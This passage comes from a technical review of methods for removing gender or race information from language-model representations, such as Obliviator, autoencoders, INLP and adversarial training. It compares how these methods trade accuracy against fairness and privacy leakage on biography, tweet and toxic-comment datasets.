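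The ranking is reversed on the tweets, where FaRM and KRaM hid race better and lost only 1.9 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear projection, which has to discard many dimensions when the vectors encode an attribute nonlinearly. FaRM lost 24 points on the biographies, so a method's loss on one dataset is a poor guide to its loss on the other.

### Obliviator

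Akbari and colleagues use HSIC both to remove gender and to preserve everything else. Their method, Obliviator, works in rounds, each with two steps.

In the first step, a small neural network turns the current vector xᵢ into a new vector v. Training minimises

HSIC(v, z) − a × HSIC(v, x) − b × HSIC(v, xᵢ) − c × HSIC(v, y)

The first term penalises dependence on gender. The others reward dependence on the original vector x, on the vector at the start of the round and, if occupation labels are available, on the occupation y. With labels, the weight c on the occupation term is 4 and the other two weights are at most 0.05, so the labels dominate. Otherwise, c is zero.

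HSIC adds many separate dependences into one total, so the network can keep the total high while losing a weak dependence that helps predict occupation. The second step counteracts this by solving an eigenvalue problem to find smooth functions of v that vary as closely as possible with the original vector and the other information to be kept, but have no covariance with gender. Their values become the input to the next round.

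Both the rounds and the second step seem necessary. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network with the same objective, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated without reaching chance. A network with four hidden layers did no better than one with a single hidden layer.

Akbari and colleagues also tried a deeper network at the end of the trade-off curve, where the best of their ten attackers was close to chance. It could barely predict gender even on the biographies it had trained on, which is stronger evidence that gender had been removed than a failure on new biographies would be. According to the main text, the curves come from five runs, but the appendix mentions three and describes the published curve as the lowest of them, which would make the published results conservative.

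Against the same ten attackers, the best earlier method left gender accuracy 14 points above chance on fine-tuned BERT vectors for the biographies, similar to the 12 and 13 points for race on the two tweet tasks. On vectors from BERT without fine-tuning, the best earlier method left gender accuracy eight points above chance on the biographies, and race accuracy 12 points above chance on mention prediction and nine on sentiment.

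Removing the last traces of gender takes the most time. Without occupation labels, Obliviator took 157 seconds to lower the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT vectors from 99.4% to 60%, and another 324 seconds to lower it the remaining six points to chance. With fine-tuned BERT, going from 63% to chance took 4,226 of the total 4,364 seconds.

Published results differ on how well fine-tuned models predict occupation before any erasure. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report an F1 score of 99.9, whereas the fine-tuned BERT in the R-LACE experiments reached an accuracy of 85.12%. A nearly perfect score on 28 occupations suggests that the text still contained the answer, perhaps in the opening sentence. Akbari and colleagues, who used the same split of the data for their fine-tuned model, describe a stage at which gender accuracy was about 60% and occupation accuracy about 85%. That would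 be a loss of 15 points from a baseline of 99.9, but no loss from one of 85.12%.

### Task labels and language models

When given the main-task labels for the tweets, Obliviator hid race almost completely with minimal loss of accuracy on either task. The loss was more noticeable without the labels, because the method then has no information about which part of the vector matters and can only try to preserve all of it.

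The labels helped less on BERT vectors for the biographies. Akbari and colleagues suggest that distinguishing 28 occupations takes up a larger share of the variation in the vectors than answering a yes-or-no question about a tweet, so a method that preserves the vector also preserves much of the occupation signal. The labels helped more as erasure continued and the remaining gender information was more closely tied to occupation.

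The trade-off also depended on the language model. GPT-2, an older model of about BERT's complexity, gave nearly the same curve as BERT. Vectors from two newer models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, kept more occupation accuracy at the same leakage. When Obliviator had occupation labels, Akbari and colleagues saw "only mild degradation" on DeepSeek by the time the gender information had been removed. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a fixed link between gender and occupation in the world.

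### Rebuilding the vector

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep the HSIC penalty on gender but preserve the remaining information differently. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then rebuild it. The encoder e turns the BERT vector x into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder d receives that code *and* the person's gender. Training minimises

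‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ × HSIC(e(x), z)

The code is the erased representation. Since the decoder receives the gender as an input, the code doesn't have to contain it. If the code loses anything else, the rebuilt vector is less accurate. Training uses no occupation labels.

Information theory supports this choice. If the code v is independent of gender, the information it contains about the original vector is

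I(x; v) = H(x | z) − H(x | v, z)

H stands for uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the vector given only the gender, and it depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the code is also known. If the vector can be rebuilt perfectly from the code and the gender, the second term is zero, so no other gender-free code could preserve more information.

A high HSIC between the code and the original vector gives no such guarantee. Multiplying every code by a tiny number loses no information, but a Gaussian kernel then gives nearly the same value for every pair of codes, and HSIC falls towards zero. Obliviator rescales its vectors to prevent this, but Simai and colleagues show that the two measures can still rank codes differently by how much they preserve.

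The table shows occupation accuracy on the biographies, with the corresponding gender accuracy in the second column. Chance accuracy for gender is 53.7%. For BERT, the lower Obliviator figure is without occupation labels and the higher one is with them. The other ranges presumably follow the same order.

| Language model | Gender | Occupation, before | Autoencoder | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
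| BERT | about 56 | 80.5 | about 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | about 58 | not listed | about 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | about 57 | 84.8 | 76.3 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | about 63 | 83.4 | about 81 | 66–74 |

The autoencoder therefore lowers occupation accuracy by about 6.5 points on BERT, 8.5 on DeepSeek and 2.4 on LLaMA. The drop is smallest on LLaMA mainly because the autoencoder left enough gender information for an attacker to predict gender nine points better than chance. On BERT, bringing gender accuracy closer to chance lowered occupation accuracy further. After 200 passes through the data, gender accuracy was 60.4% and occupation accuracy was 76.3%. After 500, gender accuracy was 54.7% and occupation accuracy was 72.3%, about eight points lower than without gender removal.

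Each of these gender figures is the best of three training runs of a neural network with five hidden layers. Because Akbari and colleagues had found cases where only a support vector machine detected gender, Simai and colleagues also tried one, as well as a classifier that copies the label of the most similar biographies. Neither predicted gender with more than 56.8% accuracy.

Removal was less complete for the tweets. On the mention task, the neural network in this extra test predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, but the classifier based on similar tweets reached 57.3%. Accuracy on the mention task itself was about 70%, roughly what Obliviator achieves with task labels at the same leakage. A statistical test of independence found no link between the code and race in samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets, it found a link in 13 of 20 samples on the mention task and 10 of 20 on the sentiment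 task. The codes still depend on race, and an attacker with enough data could in principle use this.

One result in the same paper suggests a much smaller loss of accuracy, but it is incomplete. When Simai and colleagues rebuilt every BERT vector as if the person had the same gender, a new classifier predicted occupation with about 80% accuracy, only 0.6 points below the original. The rebuilt vectors depend only on the code, so they cannot contain more information about occupation than the code does. Yet classifiers trained directly on the code reached only 72% to 75% when gender accuracy was near chance. The rebuilding experiment may have used a weaker penalty on gender, or the classifiers trained on the code may have missed some of its occupation information. Testing how well an attacker could recover the original gender from the rebuilt vectors would help settle the question, but the paper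 doesn't report this for BERT.

### Two accounts of Obliviator

The autoencoder's lead of 13 to 18 points on BERT depends on how well Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator. They trained each method with five random seeds and kept the seed with the highest total of

occupation accuracy − gender accuracy

over all the points on its curve. They applied the same rule to both methods, but it differs from the original authors' choice of the lowest curve. It also doesn't necessarily select the best Obliviator run near chance, where they make the comparison, because early rounds with a lot of leakage count just as much.

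Their results for DeepSeek disagree with those of Akbari and colleagues. With occupation labels, Obliviator's accuracy apparently fell from 84.8% to about 70%, a loss that is hard to call mild. Without labels, it kept an accuracy of about 50% on DeepSeek and 56% on BERT, whereas Akbari and colleagues found that DeepSeek gave the better curve.

The two teams seem to have run Obliviator quite differently. Simai and colleagues used at most 15 rounds. Akbari and colleagues' published timings for BERT without labels imply about 90 rounds or more, and they regard gradual change as essential to the method. They also found that training on all the data at once consistently worked better than training on batches, whereas Simai and colleagues timed Obliviator with batches of 16,384. If Simai and colleagues also used these settings for the accuracy comparison, Obliviator may have been at a disadvantage.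 This doesn't affect the autoencoder's own accuracy, but it makes the size of its lead over Obliviator uncertain.

### How much of the cost comes from the task

Leaving aside the disputed Obliviator runs, later methods lost less occupation accuracy than FaRM, which lost 25 points. LEOPARD lost 14.5 points and the autoencoder about 6.5. Both started from BERT vectors with about 80% occupation accuracy, and gender accuracy afterwards was about 56%. The correlation between gender and occupation was the same for all three methods, so it cannot explain most of FaRM's loss, even allowing for differences between the attackers.

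Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable. The autoencoder's guarantee assumes that gender is independent of everything else represented in the vector. In the biographies, occupation is correlated with gender, so a code that preserved occupation perfectly would reveal something about gender.

Simai and colleagues simulated this problem with artificial data. Each vector combined three hidden numbers with a protected attribute that had four values, and only the first number was related to the attribute. They strengthened that relation from zero until the number completely determined the attribute. The attacker's accuracy stayed at chance throughout, and the code preserved the two unrelated numbers almost perfectly. The code lost more of the first number as the relation strengthened, but kept most of it up to the middle of the range. If real biographies followed the same pattern, the code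 would lose the part of the occupation signal that overlaps with gender.

A rough calculation suggests that this overlap need not cause a large loss of accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured how differently the original classifier distributed men and women among the occupations, and the differences add up to 0.57. If the true distributions differ by about as much, the base-rate limit implies that the two groups' error rates must sum to at least half of that, or 0.285. The best possible accuracy is then about 86%, which is higher than any of the original classifiers achieved on vectors from models without fine-tuning. A classifier already below that ceiling can still lose accuracy, as happened with the skewed tweets, so some of the autoencoder's 6.5-point loss may be unavoidable for BERT.

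The evidence that better language models reduce the accuracy lost to erasure is weaker. With the autoencoder, DeepSeek had higher occupation accuracy than BERT both before and after erasure, but it lost two points more at nearly the same leakage. LLaMA lost 2.4 points of occupation accuracy with gender accuracy at 63%, while BERT lost about four with gender accuracy at 60%, so part of LLaMA's advantage comes from leaving more gender information in place.

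## Does less leakage make predictions fairer?

Even the autoencoder, which reduced accuracy less than some other methods, lost about 6.5 points of occupation accuracy when it hid gender in BERT's vectors from nonlinear attackers. The usual justification for such a loss is that the predictions become fairer. Elazar and Goldberg tried to prove this for a fully guarded attribute on balanced data, but as explained earlier, their proof holds only for demographic parity.

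### What complete erasure guarantees

If a representation is independent of race, so is every prediction that a classifier computes from it, and both groups receive the label "happy" at the same rate. When half of each group's tweets are truly happy, that rate is the average of the true and false positive rates. So

TPR₀ + FPR₀ = TPR₁ + FPR₁

Elazar and Goldberg conclude that TPR₀ = TPR₁, but the two groups' sums can be equal even when their TPRs differ. In the earlier example of a single-digit representation, the sums are 1 + 0 for one group and 0.5 + 0.5 for the other, so the TPR gap is 50 percentage points.

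With two classes and balanced data, the TPR gap for one class is the accuracy gap plus the parity gap, and for the other class it is the accuracy gap minus the parity gap. (The accuracy gap is the difference in overall accuracy between the groups.) Therefore

(root mean square TPR gap)² = (parity gap)² + (accuracy gap)²

Complete erasure makes the parity gap zero and puts no limit on the accuracy gap.

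Partial erasure gives a weaker guarantee. Someone who sees only the predictions can guess each author's group from them, and with equal groups will be right with probability ½ + ½ × parity gap. An attacker who has the whole vector can do at least as well. If the best possible attacker has accuracy a, then

parity gap ≤ 2a − 1

Leakage of 55% limits the parity gap to 10 points, but leakage of 85% allows a gap of up to 70 points, which hardly restricts a classifier. Lowering leakage from 95% to 85% may therefore not make predictions any fairer.

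On skewed data, complete erasure can even work against equal opportunity. At 80% skew, the perfectly informed classifier described earlier reached parity only with a TPR gap of 37.5 points.

### Leakage from the vector and from the output

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, measured leakage in the last hidden layer, which has 300 numbers, and in the classifier's output scores. They trained sentiment classifiers on tweets with 80% skew, using frozen DeepMoji vectors as input, and tested them on balanced tweets.

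Their method changes the ensembles of adversaries from the 2018 experiments, in which nothing made the adversaries differ from one another. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden representations of two adversaries, training adds the penalty

λ × Σ ‖hᵢᵀhⱼ‖² over all pairs i ≠ j

The penalty is zero when the representations are at right angles, so it pushes each adversary to detect a different trace of race. The attacker is linear, and all figures in the table are percentages averaged over ten runs.

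| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap, positive class | TPR gap, negative class | Leakage from vector | Leakage from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

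INLP removed far more race information from the vector than any adversary did, but it lowered accuracy by three points and left most of the unfairness. The diverse adversaries lowered leakage from the vector by only one point but cut the gap for the positive class by almost three-quarters. They also raised accuracy by 2.9 points, because a classifier that relies less on dialect makes fewer mistakes on balanced tweets.

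Leakage from the vector and the output can differ this much because the last layer computes only weighted sums of the vector's 300 numbers. Suppose a vector has just two numbers, one for sentiment and one for race. A classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores race, while an attacker with weights (0, 1) recovers it perfectly. The output cannot reveal anything about race that is not in the vector. After INLP, the vector and the output leaked almost the same amount, so the classifier was apparently using nearly all the race information that a linear attacker could still find. Using that information would have helped it fit the training data, where race predicted sentiment.

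Leakage from the output is nearly a rescaled version of the parity gap. If skewed training makes the classifier favour "happy" for one dialect and "sad" for the other, the parity gap is the average of the two TPR gaps. With ordinary training this average is 40.1 points, so someone guessing race from the predicted labels would be right 70.1% of the time, which matches the leakage that Han and colleagues measured.

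Under the same assumption, the accuracy gap is half the difference between the two TPR gaps. This gap is 8.3 points for ordinary training and between 7.8 and 9.9 points for the other four methods. The adversaries therefore greatly reduced the classifier's use of dialect as a shortcut, but its accuracy still differed between the dialects by about as much as with ordinary training.

Both kinds of leakage stayed well above 50%, and Han and colleagues accept that none of these methods provides meaningful privacy.

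### Eight classifiers compared

Shen and colleagues tested the link between leakage and fairness across a wider range of methods, including their own, which uses contrastive learning. This technique moves the vectors of similar texts together and those of different texts apart. For text i, with vector hᵢ, the loss is

−average over p of log [ exp(hᵢ·hₚ/τ) / Σ exp(hᵢ·h_q/τ) ]

Here p runs over the texts in the same training batch that share i's main-task label, q runs over all the other texts in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. A second term has the same form, but p runs over texts from the same demographic group and the sign is reversed, so training mixes the groups. One version mixes them across the whole batch, and another only within each main-task class, to match equal opportunity.

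The comparison also includes diverse adversaries, INLP and three methods that leave demographic information in the vector. FairBatch changes how often it samples each group during training. The equal-opportunity loss penalises differences in training loss between groups. Gate gives the classifier each person's group as an extra input and balances the training data.

The tweets had 80% skew in training and none in testing. The biography experiments used BERT without fine-tuning. Each cell gives accuracy, TPR gap and leakage in percent, averaged over five runs.

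| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 / 38.8 / 87.9 | 82.3 / 14.9 / 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 / 14.4 / 86.7 | 82.3 / 11.4 / 97.6 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6 / 9.6 / 78.8 | 81.9 / 9.4 / 88.6 |
| Contrastive, whole batch | 75.8 / 11.9 / 54.2 | 82.1 / 15.7 / 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within class | 74.1 / 15.9 / 80.1 | 81.8 / 14.8 / 84.9 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 / 9.4 / 88.4 | 82.2 / 10.5 / 98.0 |
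| Equal-opportunity loss | 75.2 / 9.9 / 85.7 | 81.7 / 11.6 / 97.2 |
| Gate | 76.2 / 9.9 / 100 | 83.7 / 9.6 / 100 |

Gate reveals the protected attribute completely but is among the fairest methods on both datasets. The whole-batch contrastive method leaked least on the biographies but had the largest TPR gap there. Shen and colleagues grouped the methods into five families, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each family's runs and drew 20,000 samples from each. The correlation between low leakage and a small TPR gap was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. They conclude that hiding an attribute in the representation does not imply fair predictions.

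The experiment shows that leakage is a poor guide to which of several different methods is fairest. It provides less evidence about thorough erasure, because leakage stayed above 76% in 15 of the 16 cases. At that level the limit on the parity gap is more than 50 points, so there is little theoretical reason to expect leakage and fairness to be correlated. The exception is the whole-batch contrastive method on the tweets, which had leakage of 54.2%. Its parity gap could be at most about eight points if the attacker was close to the best possible, and its TPR gap fell from 38.8 to 11.9 points. If the accuracy gap between dialects was again about eight points, it would account for much of the remaining TPR gap and explain why four very different methods all ended with a TPR gap between 9.4 and 9.9 points.

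The contrastive method was also trained with much less weight on hiding gender than on hiding race. In the whole-batch version, the contrastive terms had a weight of 0.00012 on the biographies, where the method hid gender, and 0.020 on the tweets, where it hid race. Shen and colleagues attribute the method's poor results on the biographies to the number of occupations. When they kept only nurses and surgeons, its balance of accuracy and fairness was among the best, but with eight occupations it was the worst.

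Unlike Gate, complete erasure bounds the parity gap of every classifier later trained on the vectors, including classifiers for tasks nobody had planned. A small TPR gap describes only the classifier tested. Gate also offers no privacy, since anyone who intercepted its vectors would learn every person's group.

### Words about a group and words by a group

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) make a related argument about a model's associations with words that refer to groups, such as a link between "woman" and "nurse". They imagine a population of northerners, easterners, southerners and westerners who share a vocabulary of seven words. Each group uses another group's name as a complaint. For example, southerners use "northern" negatively, while northerners never use the word.

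A sentiment classifier trained on this population learns that "northern" is negative. If an engineer neutralises the word to be fair to northerners, the classifier loses a useful clue to southerners' sentiment and becomes no more accurate on text by northerners. Removing an association improves performance for the group it concerns only if that group uses the words more often than others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues doubt that this condition generally holds. They cite a study of Chinese social media in which the names of male pop stars were among the best predictors that a writer was a young woman.

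Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 language models. They used three tests to measure how strongly each model associated "he" and "she" with 60 occupations. They measured fairness by comparing how well each model's guesses for missing words matched men's answers and women's answers. One model, RoBERTa-base, was among the most biased on one association test but had one of the smallest differences between how well its guesses matched men's and women's answers. They conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only the signs of the correlations, and the three association tests often gave conflicting results. Their thought experiment is the stronger part of their case, because one example is enough to show that bias and fairness can be independent.

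### Fairness after nearly complete erasure

Methods that bring leakage close to chance are a better test of whether erasure makes predictions fairer. Akbari and colleagues measured fairness at several stages of erasing race from the DeepMoji vectors. The table gives percentages and percentage points.

| Skew | Attackers' accuracy on race | Sentiment accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
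| 50% | Before erasure | 75.4 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 55 | 74.5 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| 80% | Before erasure | 72.4 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| 80% | 75 | 70.4 | 22.9 | 23.5 |
| 80% | 65 | 64.1 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 80% | 55 | 57.8 | 6.7 | 9.2 |

Erasure made the predictions fairer, mostly by narrowing the parity gap. If the test tweets were balanced, as the earlier check suggested, these figures imply that the accuracy gap between dialects rose from about 8.3 to 8.8 points without skew and fell from about 7.0 to 6.2 points at 80% skew. At 80% skew, the last stage of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by a further 6.3 points and did not reduce the TPR gap.

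At 80% skew, the classifiers of Shen and colleagues started from almost the same point, with 72.3% accuracy and a TPR gap of 38.8 points. FairBatch reduced the gap to 9.4 points and raised accuracy to 75.1%. Obliviator reached a similar gap, but its accuracy was 64.1% when attackers could still predict race 65% of the time, and 57.8% when they could predict it 55% of the time. Erasure was therefore 11 to 17 points less accurate than FairBatch for similar fairness. Part of the difference may arise because FairBatch trains on sentiment labels, which this version of Obliviator did not use. But someone who wants only equal error rates gains little from erasure in return for the lower accuracy.

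For mention prediction, Obliviator lowered the TPR gap from 21.1 to 4.2 points and the parity gap from 21.9 to 0.6. On the biographies, the TPR gap fell from 15.7 to 4.6 points with BERT and from 15.2 to 6.6 with DeepSeek. Akbari and colleagues do not list occupation accuracy alongside these figures, so readers cannot tell from them how much accuracy was lost to reach a given level of fairness.

The parity gap on the biographies fell much less, from an average of 2.04 points per occupation to 1.47 with BERT. Men and women in this collection have different occupations, so even a perfect classifier would have an average gap of about 1.62 points, based on the number of men and women that Shen and colleagues list for each occupation. BERT's original classifier exaggerated the real differences between men and women, and after erasure its predictions slightly understated them. The remaining gaps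 were large enough that someone who saw only the predicted occupations could guess gender with at least 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male".

Two other erasure studies from 2026 also found fairer predictions. Simai and colleagues report that on tweet sentiment, their autoencoder gives a better trade-off between accuracy and both the parity and TPR gaps than earlier methods. On Stack Exchange, Shao and colleagues got the smallest TPR gaps for users' display names by erasing information from profile texts, which worked better in all four communities than using labels for the attribute itself. They suggest that profiles contain related cues, such as place names, affiliations and signs of seniority, that a coarse label leaves out.

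### Training for equal error rates

The simplest way to aim for equal error rates is to reweight the training data. At 80% skew, 100 tweets include 40 happy tweets in African-American English and 10 in Standard American English. Weighting the former by 0.625 and the latter by 2.5 makes each group count as 25 tweets. If the sad tweets are also weighted by 0.625 for their more common dialect and 2.5 for their less common one, dialect no longer predicts sentiment. In *Balancing out Bias* (2021), Han, Baldwin and Cohn show that an objective of this kind is a proxy for equal opportunity.

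A fairness penalty in the loss has a similar effect. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, proposed two such losses. One of them is

L + λ × Σ |L(y, g) − L(y)|

L(y) is the average loss on texts of class y, L(y, g) is the average for group g within that class, and the sum runs over all classes and groups. If the classifier does worse on happy tweets in one dialect, reducing the penalty means improving on those tweets or doing worse on the other happy tweets. The eight-way comparison used the other version.

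On the biographies, no method in that comparison lost more than 0.6 points of accuracy. At a TPR gap of about 9.5 points, Gate was 83.7% accurate and the diverse adversaries 81.9%, so using gender was 1.8 points more accurate than partly suppressing it. Gate requires each person's gender to make a prediction, which an employer may not know or may not be allowed to use. Among methods without this requirement, leaving gender information in the vector had no consistent advantage. INLP and the equal-opportunity loss had TPR gaps of 11.4 and 11.6 points, and INLP was 0.6 points more accurate.

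### Toxic comments

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (2025), aimed for equal accuracy in each group. Their loss is the squared difference between the two groups' classification losses:

(L(group 1) − L(group 0))²

Each group's loss gives extra weight to the rarer class. They tested this method on 24,783 tweets, grouped by the author's dialect, and on comments from Civil Comments, grouped by whether the target was a man or a woman. They also tested the equal-opportunity loss given above and an adversarial method. They tried three kinds of neural network, training only the last layer of each. The table shows the results for BERT.

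| Data and method | Overall accuracy | Larger group | Smaller group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, ordinary training | 88.8 | 90.4 | 84.5 | 5.9 |
| Tweets, accuracy-parity loss | 87.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 0.1 |
| Tweets, equal-opportunity loss | 87.6 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 1.0 |
| Tweets, adversarial | 86.3 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 2.4 |
| Comments, ordinary training | 84.7 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 3.9 |
| Comments, accuracy-parity loss | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 |
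| Comments, equal-opportunity loss | 84.4 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 1.8 |
| Comments, adversarial | 83.6 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 1.3 |

The accuracy-parity loss almost closed the gap while lowering accuracy by 1.5 points on the tweets and 0.3 on the comments. The adversarial method lowered accuracy more on both datasets and left a larger gap. However, the comparison unfairly favours the accuracy-parity loss because the other two methods aim at different kinds of fairness.

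Most of the drop in overall accuracy on the tweets is due to the groups' unequal sizes. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points for the larger group and rose by 2.8 for the smaller one. If the groups had been the same size, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.1 points.

Equal accuracy can also hide how often a moderation system wrongly flags harmless tweets, which is the harm that matters most to the people it affects. Annotators marked 97% of the tweets in African-American English as toxic, compared with 75% of those in Standard American English. A classifier that flagged every tweet in African-American English would be 97% accurate on those tweets, yet it would wrongly flag all 302 harmless ones. The labels may also be biased, because earlier research found that markers of the dialect were strongly associated with annotators' judgements of toxicity.

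*Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, does report false positives. With BERT, the share of harmless test tweets wrongly flagged fell from 13.3% to 8.8% for African-American English and rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for Standard American English. But the test set was a fifth of the data, which leaves only about 60 harmless tweets in African-American English, so the improvement for that group amounts to about three tweets. Overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points, a third of the loss in the 2025 paper on the same tweets.

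Both versions also train a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another network. It learns to minimise

α × classification loss + (1 − α) × fairness loss

for every α between 0 and 1. A moderator can then see the whole range of trade-offs and choose one without training a new classifier each time. In the 2022 experiments with BERT, α = 1 gave 92.0% accuracy with a gap of 6.1 points between the dialects, α = 0.5 gave 91.8% with a gap of 1.8, and α = 0 gave 91.5% with a gap of 0.1. Most of the improvement in fairness therefore came with about half of the loss in accuracy.

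### Language models that classify from a prompt

Many people now classify text by prompting a large language model. If the model is closed, they usually cannot alter its hidden vectors and have to work with its answers. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) takes this approach with biographies and toxic comments. It prompts the model for a person's occupation and, separately, their sex, then adjusts the predictions. The method therefore uses the demographic information that erasure would remove.

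Another option is to choose a fairer model. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 16 open language models with up to nine billion parameters on 30,000 of the biographies. Each model had to choose one of the 28 occupations without seeing any examples. The gap is half the sum of the differences between the shares of men and women assigned to each occupation, so it measures demographic parity. These are seven of the models, ordered from the smallest gap to the largest:

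| Model | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 22.3 | 60.7 |
| Gemma3-1B | 22.3 | 49.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 24.3 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.3 | 47.1 |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.7 | 56.8 |

All seven were much less accurate than the classifiers trained on BERT's vectors, which reached about 80%. More accurate models did not have consistently smaller or larger gaps.

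The real occupations of the men and women in the collection differ by about 22.7 points on this measure, so a perfect classifier would have a larger gap than Gemma3-4B. SmolLM2-1.7B has by far the smallest gap of the seven and is the best choice of all 16 models for someone who gives parity enough weight. But professors make up 30.0% of the sample, so answering "professor" every time would be more accurate than SmolLM2-1.7B and would have no parity gap.

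## One benchmark, seven rules for choosing the model

The best strength for a single method depends on the user's priorities, just as the best of the 16 language models depends on the weight given to parity. A published loss of accuracy describes only the strength that the experimenters picked. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) tested how much that choice matters by comparing four methods on the same biographies, using seven different rules to choose each method's model. Each method was best under at least one rule.

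### The experiment

About 30% of the biographies are labeled for economic status as well as gender. An earlier team derived the economic label from the person's home country, which they classed as wealthy or not. Combining the two labels gives four groups. The methods were INLP, a single adversary, diverse adversaries, and a "label-aware" adversary that also receives the occupation.

Han and colleagues measured fairness as 100 minus an overall TPR gap. For each occupation, they added up how far each group's TPR lay from the average, then took the root mean square of these sums over the 28 occupations. The ordinary classifier had about 82% accuracy and 58% fairness.

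To rank the chosen models, they used the distance to an ideal point, where accuracy and fairness are both 100%:

distance = √[(100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²]

For example, a model with 68.1% accuracy and 79.5% fairness falls short of 100% by 31.9 and 20.5 points, so its distance is √(31.9² + 20.5²) = 37.9. A shorter distance is better.

Each model was chosen on a development set, kept apart from the training data, and scored on a separate test set. Each cell below gives test accuracy, fairness and distance.

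| Rule for choosing the model | INLP | Single adversary | Diverse adversaries | Label-aware adversary | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 81.4 / 62.4 / 41.9 | 64.6 / 83.7 / 39.0 | 68.1 / 79.5 / 37.9 | 69.7 / 78.8 / 36.9 | Label-aware |
| Best accuracy | 81.4 / 62.4 / 41.9 | 81.5 / 59.5 / 44.6 | 81.4 / 59.3 / 44.7 | 81.3 / 58.6 / 45.4 | INLP |
| Best accuracy with fairness up at least 5 points | 53.8 / 75.0 / 52.6 | 71.5 / 67.3 / 43.3 | 73.4 / 68.8 / 41.0 | 70.4 / 73.9 / 39.5 | Label-aware |
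| Best accuracy with fairness up at least 10 points | 53.8 / 75.0 / 52.6 | 68.8 / 72.1 / 41.8 | 69.7 / 73.2 / 40.5 | 70.0 / 75.0 / 39.0 | Label-aware |
| Best fairness | 29.8 / 100.0 / 70.2 | 51.6 / 90.2 / 49.4 | 61.8 / 88.6 / 39.9 | 37.9 / 99.0 / 62.1 | Diverse |
| Best fairness with accuracy down at most 5 points | 81.4 / 62.4 / 41.9 | 79.1 / 64.5 / 41.2 | 80.4 / 64.7 / 40.4 | 79.9 / 61.1 / 43.8 | Diverse |
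| Best fairness with accuracy down at most 10 points | 81.4 / 62.4 / 41.9 | 79.1 / 64.5 / 41.2 | 74.2 / 67.0 / 41.9 | 74.9 / 65.4 / 42.8 | Single |

INLP lowers accuracy by less than one point, about 28 points or about 52 points, depending on the rule used to choose the model. The label-aware adversary lowers it by anywhere from less than one point to 44 points.

Choosing for accuracy alone gives four models with almost identical accuracy, and INLP ranks first because its model is about three points fairer than the next. If fairness is the only criterion, the chosen classifier is useless. INLP's fairest model has 29.8% accuracy, and professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so it almost certainly predicts "professor" nearly every time. A classifier that always predicts "professor" classifies every professor correctly and everyone else incorrectly in each demographic group, so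 it has no TPR gap.

The other rules set a limit on either accuracy or fairness and maximise the other. One requires a fairness gain of at least five points, which means a fairness score of at least 63%. INLP's most accurate model had a fairness score of only 54.4% on the development set, so this rule excluded it and selected a model with 53.8% accuracy.

Loosening a limit can also change which method ranks first. When the permitted accuracy loss rose from five points to ten, the diverse adversaries lost another 6.2 points of accuracy and gained 2.3 points of fairness. Their distance grew from 40.4 to 41.9, and the single adversary, whose selected model stayed the same, moved into first place.

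These winners also depend on judging the models by distance under every rule. If each rule's winner were instead the method that scored highest on the quantity that rule maximises, four of the seven winners would change. For example, INLP would win on fairness, and the single adversary would win on accuracy by 0.1 points. Each method would still win at least once.

Some of the differences are too small to trust. In the first row, the label-aware adversary leads the diverse adversaries by one point of distance, but its standard deviation across runs was 4.9 points for accuracy and 7.7 for fairness.

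The development set may also have been too small to measure fairness across four groups. INLP's fairest model scored 100.0% for fairness on the test set but only 86.6% on the development set, even though a classifier that always gives the same answer has no TPR gap on any data. Empty groups are a likely cause. One of the four groups contains only two of the 221 rappers in the training set, and the development set is less than a sixth as large, so it may have had no rappers from that group. The software would then have had to fill in a missing rate.

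### The frontier and the distance

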